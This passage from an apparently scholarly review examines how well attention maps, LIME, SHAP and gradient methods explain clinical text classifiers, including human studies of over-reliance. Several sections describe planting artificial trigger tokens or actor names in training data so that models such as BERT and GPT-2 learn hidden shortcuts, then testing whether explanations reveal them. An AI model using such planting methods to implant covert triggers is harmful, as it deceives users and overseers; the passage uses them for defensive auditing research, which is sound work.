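The entropy-weighted list from integrated gradients looked best to the human judge. But when the researchers removed tokens from 500 test documents in the order of these global scores, that ranking did about as badly as a random one. LRP's entropy-weighted ranking did slightly better than its simple-average ranking. The list that looked most plausible was therefore a poor guide to which tokens affected the classifier's predictions. The same gap between plausibility and faithfulness appears in explanations of single documents.

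Listing phrases also removes their context. When the model placed applicants in the highest of the three care groups but the assessors had chosen the middle one, the top phrase was "not". Interpreting it requires reading the sentences it came from, which Şerbetci and colleagues admit is laborious.

### SHAP and integrated gradients on reports of trials

Zhou and colleagues compared SHAP with integrated gradients on their classifier of methodological rigour, a fine-tuned BioLinkBERT (an encoder pretrained on biomedical articles). Its accuracy was 87.9% on its validation data. For the explanations, the team drew 200 articles spread evenly over the predicted probabilities, so that doubtful cases were as common as clear ones. Accuracy on this sample was 70.5%.

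Their version of AOPC handles tokens with positive and negative scores separately. They mask the positive tokens, strongest first, and record how far the probability of "rigorous" falls. Then they return to the full text, mask the negative tokens and record how far the probability rises. The final value is the average of these changes over all steps.

| Method | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
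|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (partition explainer) | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, given token positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, given the tokens as well | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

SHAP and integrated gradients have nearly the same total, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.200 to 0.244 and 0.202 to 0.247. But integrated gradients was better at finding words that made an article look rigorous, and SHAP was better at finding words that counted against it. The totals still match because scores are much higher on the positive part, which gets more weight when a method marks more tokens as positive. Judging from the averages, SHAP marked roughly three quarters of tokens as positive and integrated gradients roughly two thirds.

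The study did not test attention, so it does not show how an attention map of the same classifier would have compared. Zhou and colleagues consider both SHAP and integrated gradients suitable for use alongside the classifier, and integrated gradients was faster.

### Equally faithful, but different words

The two methods scored the same but agreed only weakly on individual tokens. Over all 80,901 tokens, their token scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.367 and a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.192, which means the methods put only about 60% of token pairs in the same order.

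A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an abstract contains "randomly" and "blind", and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.90. Masking either word lowers this to 0.50, and masking both lowers it to 0.20. One method ranks "randomly" first and the other ranks "blind" first. Both have an AOPC of 0.55, the average of the drops in probability, 0.40 and 0.70. If the software highlights only the top word, the two methods give different explanations that are equally good by this test.

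Some of the disagreement probably has more ordinary causes. The partition explainer scored many tokens only in chunks, while integrated gradients scored each one individually. The two methods also used different versions of an empty text as their baseline. Most of the 80,901 tokens hardly matter to the classifier, so their ranking by importance is largely noise.

For someone checking an article, this means a highlighted word is one of the words the classifier responded to, but an unhighlighted word may have mattered just as much. If a library switched from SHAP to integrated gradients, its readers would see different words highlighted even though the classifier had not changed. Agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but both can miss the same evidence. If the decision depends on one particular word, it is safer to mask that word and run the classifier again.

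The methods agreed better across the whole collection than on single abstracts. When Zhou and colleagues added up the scores of each frequent token, both methods' lists included terms for study design, such as "cohort", "pilot", "randomly" and "blind", which fit the criteria that human appraisers use. Readers can therefore rely on either method with more confidence to learn what the classifier responds to in general than to explain its output for a single abstract.

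Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, found a different kind of disagreement. They trained four transformers to recognise serious cases among side-effect reports sent to the Swedish Medical Products Agency. The models were almost equally accurate, at 81.3% to 83.0%. They then scored every word in 2,997 reports with integrated gradients and with expected gradients, a related method that uses real reports as starting points instead of an artificial empty one.

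With integrated gradients, the word rankings of any two models had a $\tau$ between 0.22 and 0.34, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 with expected gradients. Agreement with integrated gradients was higher, from 0.35 to 0.49, on the words that the agency's staff use to filter for serious reports. All four models gave these words higher scores than other words, but they differed over which mattered most. KB-BERT, trained on general Swedish, gave most importance to words about hallucinations, breathing disorders and suicide, and less to words about ambulances.

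If an agency replaced one of these models with another, it would get nearly the same accuracy but a noticeably different explanation of what makes a report serious. It could not easily tell how much of the difference came from the model, because how similar two models appear depends heavily on the explanation method.

### GPT-4o as the explainer

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a language model could replace SHAP. They gave GPT-4o a function that masks chosen tokens and returns the classifier's new output. GPT-4o first masked each token individually, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally scored the tokens in batches of twenty. One version gave GPT-4o only the positions of the tokens, and the other added the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour.

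Both versions did badly, and access to the words made almost no difference. Their scores had practically no correlation with those of SHAP or integrated gradients, and both scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, which contradicts the human criteria. The classifier runs cannot explain the poor results, because GPT-4o had defined importance as the change in probability and its prompt already included the effect of masking each token. It could have reproduced occlusion by copying out those numbers.

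The negative values in the table's last column mean that masking the tokens GPT-4o had marked as evidence *against* rigour also lowered the probability of rigour. Zhou and colleagues checked for a mix-up of signs by reversing all the scores, and the totals fell to −0.019 and −0.028. This drop was almost guaranteed, because reversing the signs in their formula reverses the total. A simpler reading is that masking almost any sizeable group of tokens lowers this classifier's probability of rigour. The study did not include a random ranking, which would have shown how much of GPT-4o's 0.025 to 0.029 comes from that effect alone.

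GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about one US dollar per article. The researchers tested a version from November 2024 with only two prompts and no worked examples, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with the same function.

### Studies that tested their highlights

Several other clinical studies have checked LIME or a gradient method by removing words, though mostly on a small scale. *TT-XAI* (2025) used LIME on a classifier that predicts long hospital stays. For 20 correctly classified cases, it plotted the predicted probability as LIME's top words were removed. The area under this curve (lower is better) was 0.742 for ordinary LIME and 0.668 for a version that masks only keywords and clinical terms. Masking fewer candidate words seems to help, which fits LIME's difficulties with long texts. But even 0.668 suggests that the probability stayed high for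 much of the removal, so either the notes contained much redundant evidence or LIME had missed the words the classifier relied on.

*Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* uses 5,000 to 10,000 masked copies of each text for LIME. It adds deletion curves and stability checks because LIME's scores vary with the copies sampled. *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models for neuroradiology protocol* tests faithfulness and plausibility separately, while other studies conflate them. It tests faithfulness by erasing the word that integrated gradients scored highest, or lowest, and measuring the classifier's accuracy. A radiologist assessed plausibility by rating how strongly each top word would influence the choice of scan.

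*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports a triage experiment on invented patient descriptions, the main test here that measures LIME and KernelSHAP side by side. Its models return probabilities in a single pass, and 512 masked copies took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per text. Short texts therefore largely avoid the long computing times that made both methods impractical for discharge summaries. None of these four tests included attention.

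### Studies that only displayed them

In *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023) used both an attention-based method and LIME to explain encoders that detect five conditions, including depression and anxiety, from Reddit posts. Their attention method, AGRAD, multiplies each attention weight by the negative gradient of the training loss, so a word scores high if more attention to it would make the correct label more likely. For each post, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words belonged to categories such as social or emotional language.

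They did not test AGRAD or LIME for faithfulness. They reported AGRAD in the main text and moved LIME to the supplement because AGRAD showed "more pronounced differences" between the models they compared. That is a weak reason to prefer AGRAD, because a noisier method would also show larger differences.

*AttentionDep* (2025) highlights words by their attention weights to explain how a model grades the severity of depression in posts. It justifies this by arguing that a word's attention weight scales the derivative of the output with respect to that word. But the derivative has other factors, which can make it small or negative. The model gave attention to "disgustingly" in posts with minimal depression, and the paper takes this as evidence that the model struggles to tell mild cases from healthy ones. Attention weights don't show whether a word counted for or against a label, so "disgustingly"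 may equally have counted towards the correct one.

*WellDunn* (2024) compared attention with explanations written by experts and found an overlap of 0.0 for two large language models, LLaMA and MedAlpaca. It concluded that the models' explanations would mislead users. The comparison measures only plausibility, and the zero overlap may reflect attention sinks more than what the models used.

Studies of radiology reports have mostly shown LIME or SHAP highlights and noted that they look reasonable. *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports* used SHAP on models that detect small vessel disease in the brain. The top words included "small", "vessel" and "disease", as well as "no" for healthy patients, which the paper presents as evidence that the models handle negation. But "no" would also score highly in a model that merely counts how often the word occurs.

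*Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* (Zamir, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses LIME to explain a language model that sorts chest X-ray reports into normal and abnormal with 98% accuracy. For one abnormal report, LIME gave the most weight to "spine", "thoracic", "chest" and "degenerative". Only "degenerative" describes a sign of disease, and the other three name parts of the body that a normal report could also mention, though the researchers consider the result consistent with common signs of disease. They also removed stop words before training, using a standard list that includes "no", but their LIME figures show "no" as evidence for a normal report. The text they explained may therefore differ from the text they used to train the model.

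Researchers were presenting attention weights as explanations before the current models appeared. *Attention-Based Explainability Approaches in Healthcare Natural Language Processing*, by Amjad, Ashraf and colleagues, surveys 16 studies of explainable medical text analysis. Attention was the dominant method, and most studies presented it as highlighted text or heat maps. Amjad, Ashraf and colleagues found no common benchmark and no way to rank the explanations, but they suggest that the most accurate model probably has the best attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial film-review model is a counterexample, because it is accurate but its attention map is misleading. The more recent *Clinical AI in Radiology* is more careful. It calls attention maps a common approach for language models but says that their validity is not fully established.

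### An early warning from survey data

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) warned clinical researchers about attention in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*. They used a table of answers and measurements from 33,065 participants in a Korean health survey, rather than free text. They trained four small networks with attention over the columns to recognise people with diagnosed diabetes. They left in fasting blood sugar, which doctors use to make the diagnosis, to see whether it would receive high attention weights.

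The networks had areas under the ROC curve between 0.948 and 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fasting blood sugar was not among the six variables that received the most attention in any network. All four top-six lists included the amount of walking, and some included home ownership or whether the household received a living allowance.

Attention was also unstable in two of the networks. The researchers trained each network ten times on overlapping parts of the data, and in these two the attention weights from different runs had average correlations of only 0.01 and 0.10. The other two networks drew their weights from a learned probability distribution, which raised the correlations to 0.99 and 0.66. But these correlations were higher largely because the weights were spread almost evenly over the variables.

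The study does not prove that attention misrepresented these networks. Kim and colleagues compared attention with how strongly each variable differs between people with and without diabetes, which describes the patients and not the model. A network could have relied on long-term blood sugar, which was also in the data, and made little use of the fasting value. The researchers did not remove either variable to check. Missing answers are another problem. The researchers scaled all real values to between 0 and 1 but entered missing ones as 99,999. Because the network multiplies each value by its attention weight, one missing answer could outweigh every measurement in the record, even with a weight close to zero.

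## Can the methods reveal a classifier that relies on the wrong words?

Suppose a general hospital and a cancer centre pool their reports to train a classifier, and the cancer centre prints its name at the top of every page. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so the classifier could learn to predict cancer from the name. If an explanation method highlighted the name, the developers could correct the training data before a third hospital used the classifier. To test whether the methods reveal such problems, researchers build a classifier that they already know relies on particular words.

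### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial shortcuts in film reviews and in online comments labeled as toxic or harmless. Their test works as follows:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens decide each copy's label, whatever the text says.
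3. Train one model on the original texts plus these copies, and another on the original texts alone.
4. Give both models new texts that all contain planted tokens. If one is nearly always right and the other is at chance, the successful model must be using the tokens.
5. Explain the successful model's predictions with each method and check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In a harder one, the token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

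The models trained on planted tokens classified at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, compared with 50% for the other models. On ordinary texts, the planted tokens lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the shortcut.

This design lets researchers grade an explanation without removing any words, so it avoids the circularity of deletion scores and their reliance on unnatural texts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that, unlike words marked by people, the design provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on. However, the answer is known only for the altered model, so a method that passes may still fail on a hospital's classifier.

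### LIME and gradients on BERT

Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and three kinds of gradient method, but not attention or SHAP. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first, or in the first two places when the tokens were planted as a pair. Each range covers three datasets, and the model is BERT.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
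| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from mask tokens | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Input×Gradient, signed | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

LIME almost always finds the token when a single one decides the label, but when a pair decides it, LIME often misses part of the pair. A score of 0.50 for pairs could mean that a method always finds one token and never the other. An auditor who saw only half of a pattern such as "3 out of 10" would have trouble recognising it as a shortcut.

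The length of the gradient did best on BERT, although it has no sign. On an LSTM, the same method found only about half of the tokens in a pair. Signed Input×Gradient scored perfectly for single tokens on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. It adds up positive and negative components, which can cancel. Bastings and colleagues did not test the version that Edin and colleagues used for medical coding, which takes a length instead of a sum.

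The methods' settings also affected how well they worked. For ordered pairs in full film reviews, LIME's score on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 masked copies to 0.70 with 1,000, and hardly improved with more. Replacing removed words with BERT's token for unknown words usually worked better than using its mask token, and deleting them worked worst on average.

The methods also disagreed on an ordinary film review that contained the name "eastwood". Gradient length gave the name the highest score in the sentence, LIME and signed Input×Gradient gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer's suspicion that the model judged films by their actors would have seemed right or wrong, depending on the method.

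### Attention on words that decide the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attention on text. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles could predict the label. They trained an LSTM with an attention layer, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and it classified over 97% of the reviews correctly.

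Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over eleven training runs. The attention map therefore barely highlighted the only words that mattered. Even if the LSTM had copied information from the articles to neighbouring words, an auditor would see only those neighbours highlighted.

In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review decided the label. When the second half decided it, the irrelevant articles got about as much attention as the decisive ones (roughly 12.6% and 12.0%). When the first half decided it, the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In one run, the model put nearly all its attention on the decisive articles, so anyone who had trained only that model would have concluded that attention identifies the words a classifier relies on.

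Rationale models, which select a few words and classify from those alone, did much better. Almost all the words they selected were articles, though they often included some of the useless articles too.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on bird photographs with artefacts such as watermarks and blurring. SHAP did best of five methods, with 69% of its total score falling on the altered area, which covered 40% of the image on average. Its performance depended strongly on the type of artefact, so the result is weak support for using SHAP to find an unknown one.

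### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

In a planted-shortcut test, the researchers know which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the auditor does not know what the shortcut is. They used X-rays and dog photographs rather than text, and tested four gradient-based methods but not attention, LIME or SHAP. Their shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

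When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag and the model relied on it, the explanations matched the tag's location fairly well. Their similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and the maps for those X-rays can't highlight it. Text has the same problem. If the name of a ward appears in one note out of a hundred, twenty randomly chosen notes will most likely not contain it.

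False alarms were also common. Adebayo and colleagues trained models that ignored the tag, and checked this by adding it to images and counting how often the prediction changed. When these models received a tagged X-ray of a hand, the maps still resembled the ideal map for a model that relied on the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. If an explanation highlights a hospital's name, it is therefore worth testing whether the classifier relies on the name, because the highlight alone doesn't prove it.

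They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with a gradient-based map, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The map made people a little more cautious, but they did not reject the classifier. The only method that led them to reject it tests how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance, and it did so only when they had been warned.

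*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. However, it evaluates how much information an explanation carries about a shortcut, and an auditor must also notice and interpret that information.

### Rare shortcuts and attention heads

The tokens planted in 2021 were easy to detect because they always indicated the label and appeared in at least one of every six training texts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used rarer and more natural ones. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

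When the researchers planted the names in 0.3% of the training reviews (72 reviews), replacing the original actor with the one from the negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even at 0.1%, a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

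The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads in the late layers and built an explanation method from them, Head-based Token Attribution:

$$s_i = \sum_{(\ell,h)} A^{(\ell,h)}_{Ti}\;\text{LD}\!\left(x_i^{(\ell-1)}\,W_{VO}^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{Ti}$ is the weight that the last position $T$ puts on token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The matrix $W_{VO}$ turns the token's vector into the content that the head passes on, and LD measures how far this content favours one label over the other. The sum covers only heads with a clear effect on the label. The formula therefore includes the vector's content and direction, which an ordinary attention map leaves out.

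Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores of the planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. Their method and LIME separated the two about equally well by area under the ROC curve, and both did better than integrated gradients. Their method left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needed only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6.

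This result is more favourable to attention than the beer-review result, but the comparison assumes that the auditor is already looking at names. The researchers also warn that a full stop could get a high score merely because it carries information gathered from the whole sentence, as happened in Edin and colleagues' medical coder. None of the four planted-shortcut studies tested SHAP on text or an ordinary attention map from a transformer.

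### Shortcuts found in clinical text

Researchers have documented several shortcuts in real clinical text, mostly by changing the data and comparing results.

**Demographic terms.** In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) changed only the stated gender, age or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes. They ran three BERT-based models that predict diagnoses and death in hospital. The models were about equally accurate, but they used age very differently. In BioBERT, the predicted risk of death hardly changed with age until the note said that the patient was over 90. In CORe, it followed many of the random ups and downs in the training data. All three predicted a slightly lower risk when a note described the patient as transgender, a description that occurred in only seven training cases.

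Because only one detail changed, that detail caused the difference in output. Judging whether the effect is wrong requires medical knowledge. For example, a lower probability of urinary tract disorders for men is plausible.

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether notes on patients' social history recorded drug use. Among notes that recorded none, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of those that mentioned drinking and 29% of those that did not. Removing the mentions of alcohol lowered the 66% to 55%, so the words caused some of the errors. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because the two groups of notes differ in other ways. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such notes made fewer errors, but removing the mentions of alcohol still lowered its error rate from 32% to 27%.

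The 70-billion-parameter model also made false reports more often for men who drank than for women who drank (71% against 54%). Sakib and colleagues attribute this to the patient's gender. Unlike van Aken and colleagues, they did not swap the gender in the notes, so the difference could also come from what doctors write about men and women.

**The interviewer's questions.** Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, studied interviews that researchers use to train depression detectors. A virtual interviewer chooses from 191 fixed prompts and asks follow-up questions when a participant mentions past problems. A transformer trained only on the interviewer's side reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the participant's side. With only the second half of the interviewer's prompts, the F1 was still 0.84, but with only the first half it was 0.60. In a second type of model,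 which assigns each word a probability of depression, the evidence was concentrated in questions such as "do you still go to therapy now".

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same effect in Italian interviews, with an F1 of 0.98 for the interviewer's side and 0.79 for the participant's. The evidence from the original dataset became weaker, because on its test interviews the transformer did better with the participant's words than with the interviewer's (0.68 against 0.53). Results like these show only that the questions contain a usable shortcut. A model trained on both sides could still rely on the participant's words.

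Records of what clinicians did can also reveal the outcome. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that used only administrative and care-team data from about 42.9 million hospital stays, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. They performed almost as well as published models based on full records. These were not text classifiers, but a note containing "transferred to intensive care" carries the same kind of information.

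*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combined social history notes from two sources. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III, mainly because of how the notes had been selected. A classifier can therefore use a note's source to help predict drug abuse. The researchers trained classifiers on a similar mixture, then varied how common drug abuse was in each source's test notes while keeping the overall rate constant. Performance dropped as positive cases shifted towards MIMIC-III, both for a model based on single words and for one based on sentence vectors from a transformer.

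A classifier could recognise which hospital a note came from by its abbreviations, typical phrases or order of headings, without using the hospital's name. Each word involved might get only a small score, so highlighting would be unlikely to reveal the shortcut.

The evidence on note templates is weaker. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) suggests that removing templated, site-specific text may make clinical models more robust, but its main aim was to shorten notes without losing performance. A better-documented example of standard wording becoming a shortcut comes from X-ray reports, where a classifier took the phrase "chest examination" as a sign of health.

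None of these clinical studies found its shortcut with an attention map, LIME or SHAP. In most, the researchers already suspected a shortcut and designed an experiment to test for it. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that explanations are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising a new one.

### A procedure for auditing a classifier

Auditors can still use highlights to look for suspicious words, as long as they test those words in another way. A hospital could do this to check a classifier that assigns the code for pneumonia.

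Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend first testing the explanation method on a planted shortcut. The auditor inserts an invented ward name into copies of some notes, assigns their labels based on that name, trains a second classifier on the result and checks whether the method ranks the name first. The large differences between BERT and LSTMs are a good reason to use the same type of model as the real classifier. Success shows that the method can find this kind of shortcut, but not that the real classifier is free of shortcuts.

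The auditor then scores the words in several thousand notes, including some from every hospital and department. A gradient-based method is more practical than LIME or SHAP, which take too long on long documents. Examining the errors separately also helps. When Şerbetci and colleagues examined cases where their model had overestimated care needs, the top phrases included "home respirator" and "palliative care".

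The auditor next lists the top words for each label. Which shortcuts can appear on the list depends on how the auditor combines each word's scores across notes. If "Ward 6" has an average score of 0.50 in ten notes, its total is 5, whereas "fever", with an average of 0.02 in 5,000 notes, has a total of 100. Sorting by total therefore puts "Ward 6" low on the list, while sorting by average moves it up along with thousands of phrases that occur only once. Since a shortcut in just 0.1% of the training texts can change predictions, the auditor should check both lists, and separate lists for each hospital.

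These lists can only suggest words that the classifier might be wrongly relying on. As the care assessments showed, a plausible list can be a poor guide to what affects the classifier. The lists also can't show a shortcut that isn't a word, such as the length of a note.

Masking the suspected words is the step with the strongest evidence. Suppose masking "Ward 6" lowers the average probability of pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.55, while masking a random phrase of the same length in the same notes lowers it to 0.78. The classifier then clearly responds to the ward's name. Replacing the name with another ward's is even better because the note still reads naturally, and van Aken and colleagues' study shows that this works on thousands of notes. A small change is harder to interpret, because other words, such as the name of the ward's senior doctor, may give the classifier the same information. The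 auditor should therefore also mask related words together.

If several copies of the classifier retrained with other random seeds respond to "Ward 6", the training data probably encourage the shortcut, and retraining alone will not remove it. Using a second explanation method can reveal suspicious words that the first one missed, as the "eastwood" example suggests. But none of the planted-shortcut studies measured how many more shortcuts a combination of methods finds.

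Another easy check is to train a bag-of-words model on the same notes and read its coefficients. If "Ward 6" has a large coefficient for pneumonia, the data contain the shortcut, although the transformer may not use it. In Şerbetci and colleagues' study, one of the bag-of-words lists for cognitive skills included "icd_version", apparently the name of a form field, but the transformer's top five phrases did not. They recommend using both kinds of model to explore a collection. A bag of words cannot reveal shortcuts that depend on word order beyond short phrases, so a list of coefficients with no suspicious words does not rule out a shortcut.

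All these steps depend on someone recognising a suspicious word. Researchers can avoid this by testing the classifier on notes from a hospital that supplied no training data, or by changing the mix of labels from each source, as Ding and colleagues did. These tests can expose reliance on writing style or note length, although a drop in performance doesn't identify the cause, since a new hospital may simply have different patients.

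Ding and colleagues also tested a repair. During training, the model receives the source $z$ as an extra input alongside the text $x$. For a new note, it averages its predictions over all possible sources:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

This adjustment makes the model less likely to infer the source from the wording. When positive cases shifted strongly towards MIMIC-III, the adjusted model based on sentence vectors beat the ordinary one by 0.04 to 0.06 in area under the precision-recall curve. When they shifted towards the University of Washington, where drug abuse was already more common, the adjusted model did worse by 0.01 to 0.02, because inferring the source then led to the right answer more often.

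## Do highlighted words help people check a label?

Highlighted words can help someone check a label by pointing to the evidence, but they can also make a wrong label look right. Only experiments with people can show which effect is stronger, and few such experiments have used attention, LIME or SHAP on medical text.

### Five experts and three highlighting styles

Carvallo and colleagues tested attention maps on the task of sorting medical articles by study type. They compared three encoders on 18,854 articles and chose XLNet, which had an average F1 of 0.97. BERT had 0.88 and BioBERT had 0.84. A browser extension showed the predicted type and its probability next to each abstract, and highlighted the abstract's words according to XLNet's last-layer attention, averaged over heads.

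Five medical experts from different specialties each labeled 200 articles. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the highlighted words and the predicted probability helped. The extension showed attention as a darker background, as darker text or as a bar under each word. Some abstracts appeared as plain text. The table gives the average ratings for highlighted words in the comparisons the paper reports.

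| Article type | Background colour | Text brightness | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The experts rated bars lowest for every article type, although data visualization guidelines favour them because people judge length more precisely than colour. That precision probably matters little here, since a reader mainly wants to know where to look. None of these average ratings reached 3, the middle of the scale. Ratings of the predicted probability averaged above 4 for every article type, with every highlighting style.

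The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. They rated background colour the least mentally demanding, at 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text. With plain text, they rated their own performance highest (61.6 against 55.3) and their frustration lowest (27.8 against 30.3), perhaps because they already knew the website's usual layout. With five participants and standard deviations of up to 29 points, these differences could easily be due to chance.

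The study had no LIME or SHAP condition, so the low ratings could reflect a problem with attention or with highlighting in general. It also measured the experts' opinions, not how many errors they caught. If XLNet was wrong as rarely as on the test articles, each expert saw only about six wrong labels among 200, spread over four display conditions. The model's accuracy may also explain why the experts liked the probability so much, because a confident prediction was nearly always right.

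### What clinicians say they need

Hou and Wang compared attention with LIME in a survey of 32 clinicians, mostly nurses. Each clinician saw four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in hospital: attention highlights, LIME highlights, the records of three similar patients, and GPT-4's written reasons for and against the prediction. Fifteen clinicians ranked GPT-4's reasons first and twelve ranked LIME first, but none ranked attention first. Twenty-one complained that the attention map highlighted words of little relevance, such as "of" and "with". Fourteen said that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking.

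These answers measure plausibility. Clinicians liked GPT-4's explanations best, even though GPT-4 wrote them from the note and the predicted outcome, with no information about how the classifier had decided. Hou and Wang had checked the examples beforehand for obviously wrong or irrelevant content, so the survey shows little about how clinicians would react to a bad explanation. It also did not test whether any explanation helped them spot a wrong prediction.

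One clinician wanted confidence levels or percentages, and another wanted references to treatment guidelines. Several didn't want the software to highlight the same words repeatedly. The clinicians valued highlights in intensive care because highlights are quick to read, but they preferred more detailed written reasons for less urgent work. More clinicians reported increased trust from similar patients or written reasons than from either kind of highlighting.

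Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on a system's output in their own role and workflow, whereas the AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty and errors. Word-level explanations do not directly address how to act on an output or this lack of support.

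### Over-reliance and how to detect it

People over-rely on a system when they accept its mistakes. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures this as the share of the system's wrong decisions that people accept. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who were right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer, so people must answer once before they see the prediction. The first measure is simpler, but it also counts people who would have made the same mistake on their own.

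A study with few wrong predictions can miss over-reliance. Suppose highlights raise the share of correct labels that a coder accepts from 95% to 99%, and the share of wrong labels she accepts from 30% to 60%. The effect on her overall accuracy depends on the share of labels that are wrong.

| Wrong labels among 200 | Right decisions without highlights | Right decisions with highlights |
|---|---|---|
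| 6 | 188.5 | 194.5 |
| 60 | 175.0 | 162.6 |

When six labels are wrong, highlights seem to make a reviewer more accurate, even though the average number of errors she misses doubles from 1.8 to 3.6. When 60 are wrong, highlights lower her overall accuracy. A useful study therefore includes many wrong predictions and reports results for them separately from the correct ones. The study's overall accuracy then doesn't apply to a hospital where the classifier is usually right, but readers can calculate the accuracy for that hospital from the two separate results.

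Explanation quality also varies from case to case. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, controlled the share of wrong predictions by selecting 80 of the 160 cases that three radiologists had checked. When a prediction is wrong, the study classifies its explanation as misleading if it scores well for correctness and revealing if it scores poorly. Revealing explanations are the ones that help a coder notice a mistake.

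Clinical experience may not protect against over-reliance. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with a system's predictions about whether patients needed hospitalization 86% of the time on average, and often agreed when it was wrong. Those with more years of experience agreed more often. However, interviews suggested that the cases the system got wrong were harder to judge, so some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without it.

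### Controlled studies on medical text

In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) asked 41 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, to judge the risk of bias in four trial reports each. For two of the four, a system called RobotReviewer suggested judgments and highlighted supporting text. It had learned to select such text by training on passages that earlier reviewers had quoted.

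The suggestions reduced the time per report by 25%, after adjusting for differences between reviewers. Reviewers left 91% of the suggested judgments and 62% of the highlights unchanged. Soboczenski and colleagues did not compare the final judgments with a reference standard, so the 91% could mean that the suggestions were good or that reviewers approved them too easily. The feedback included a concern that highlights might distract reviewers from examining the whole paper.

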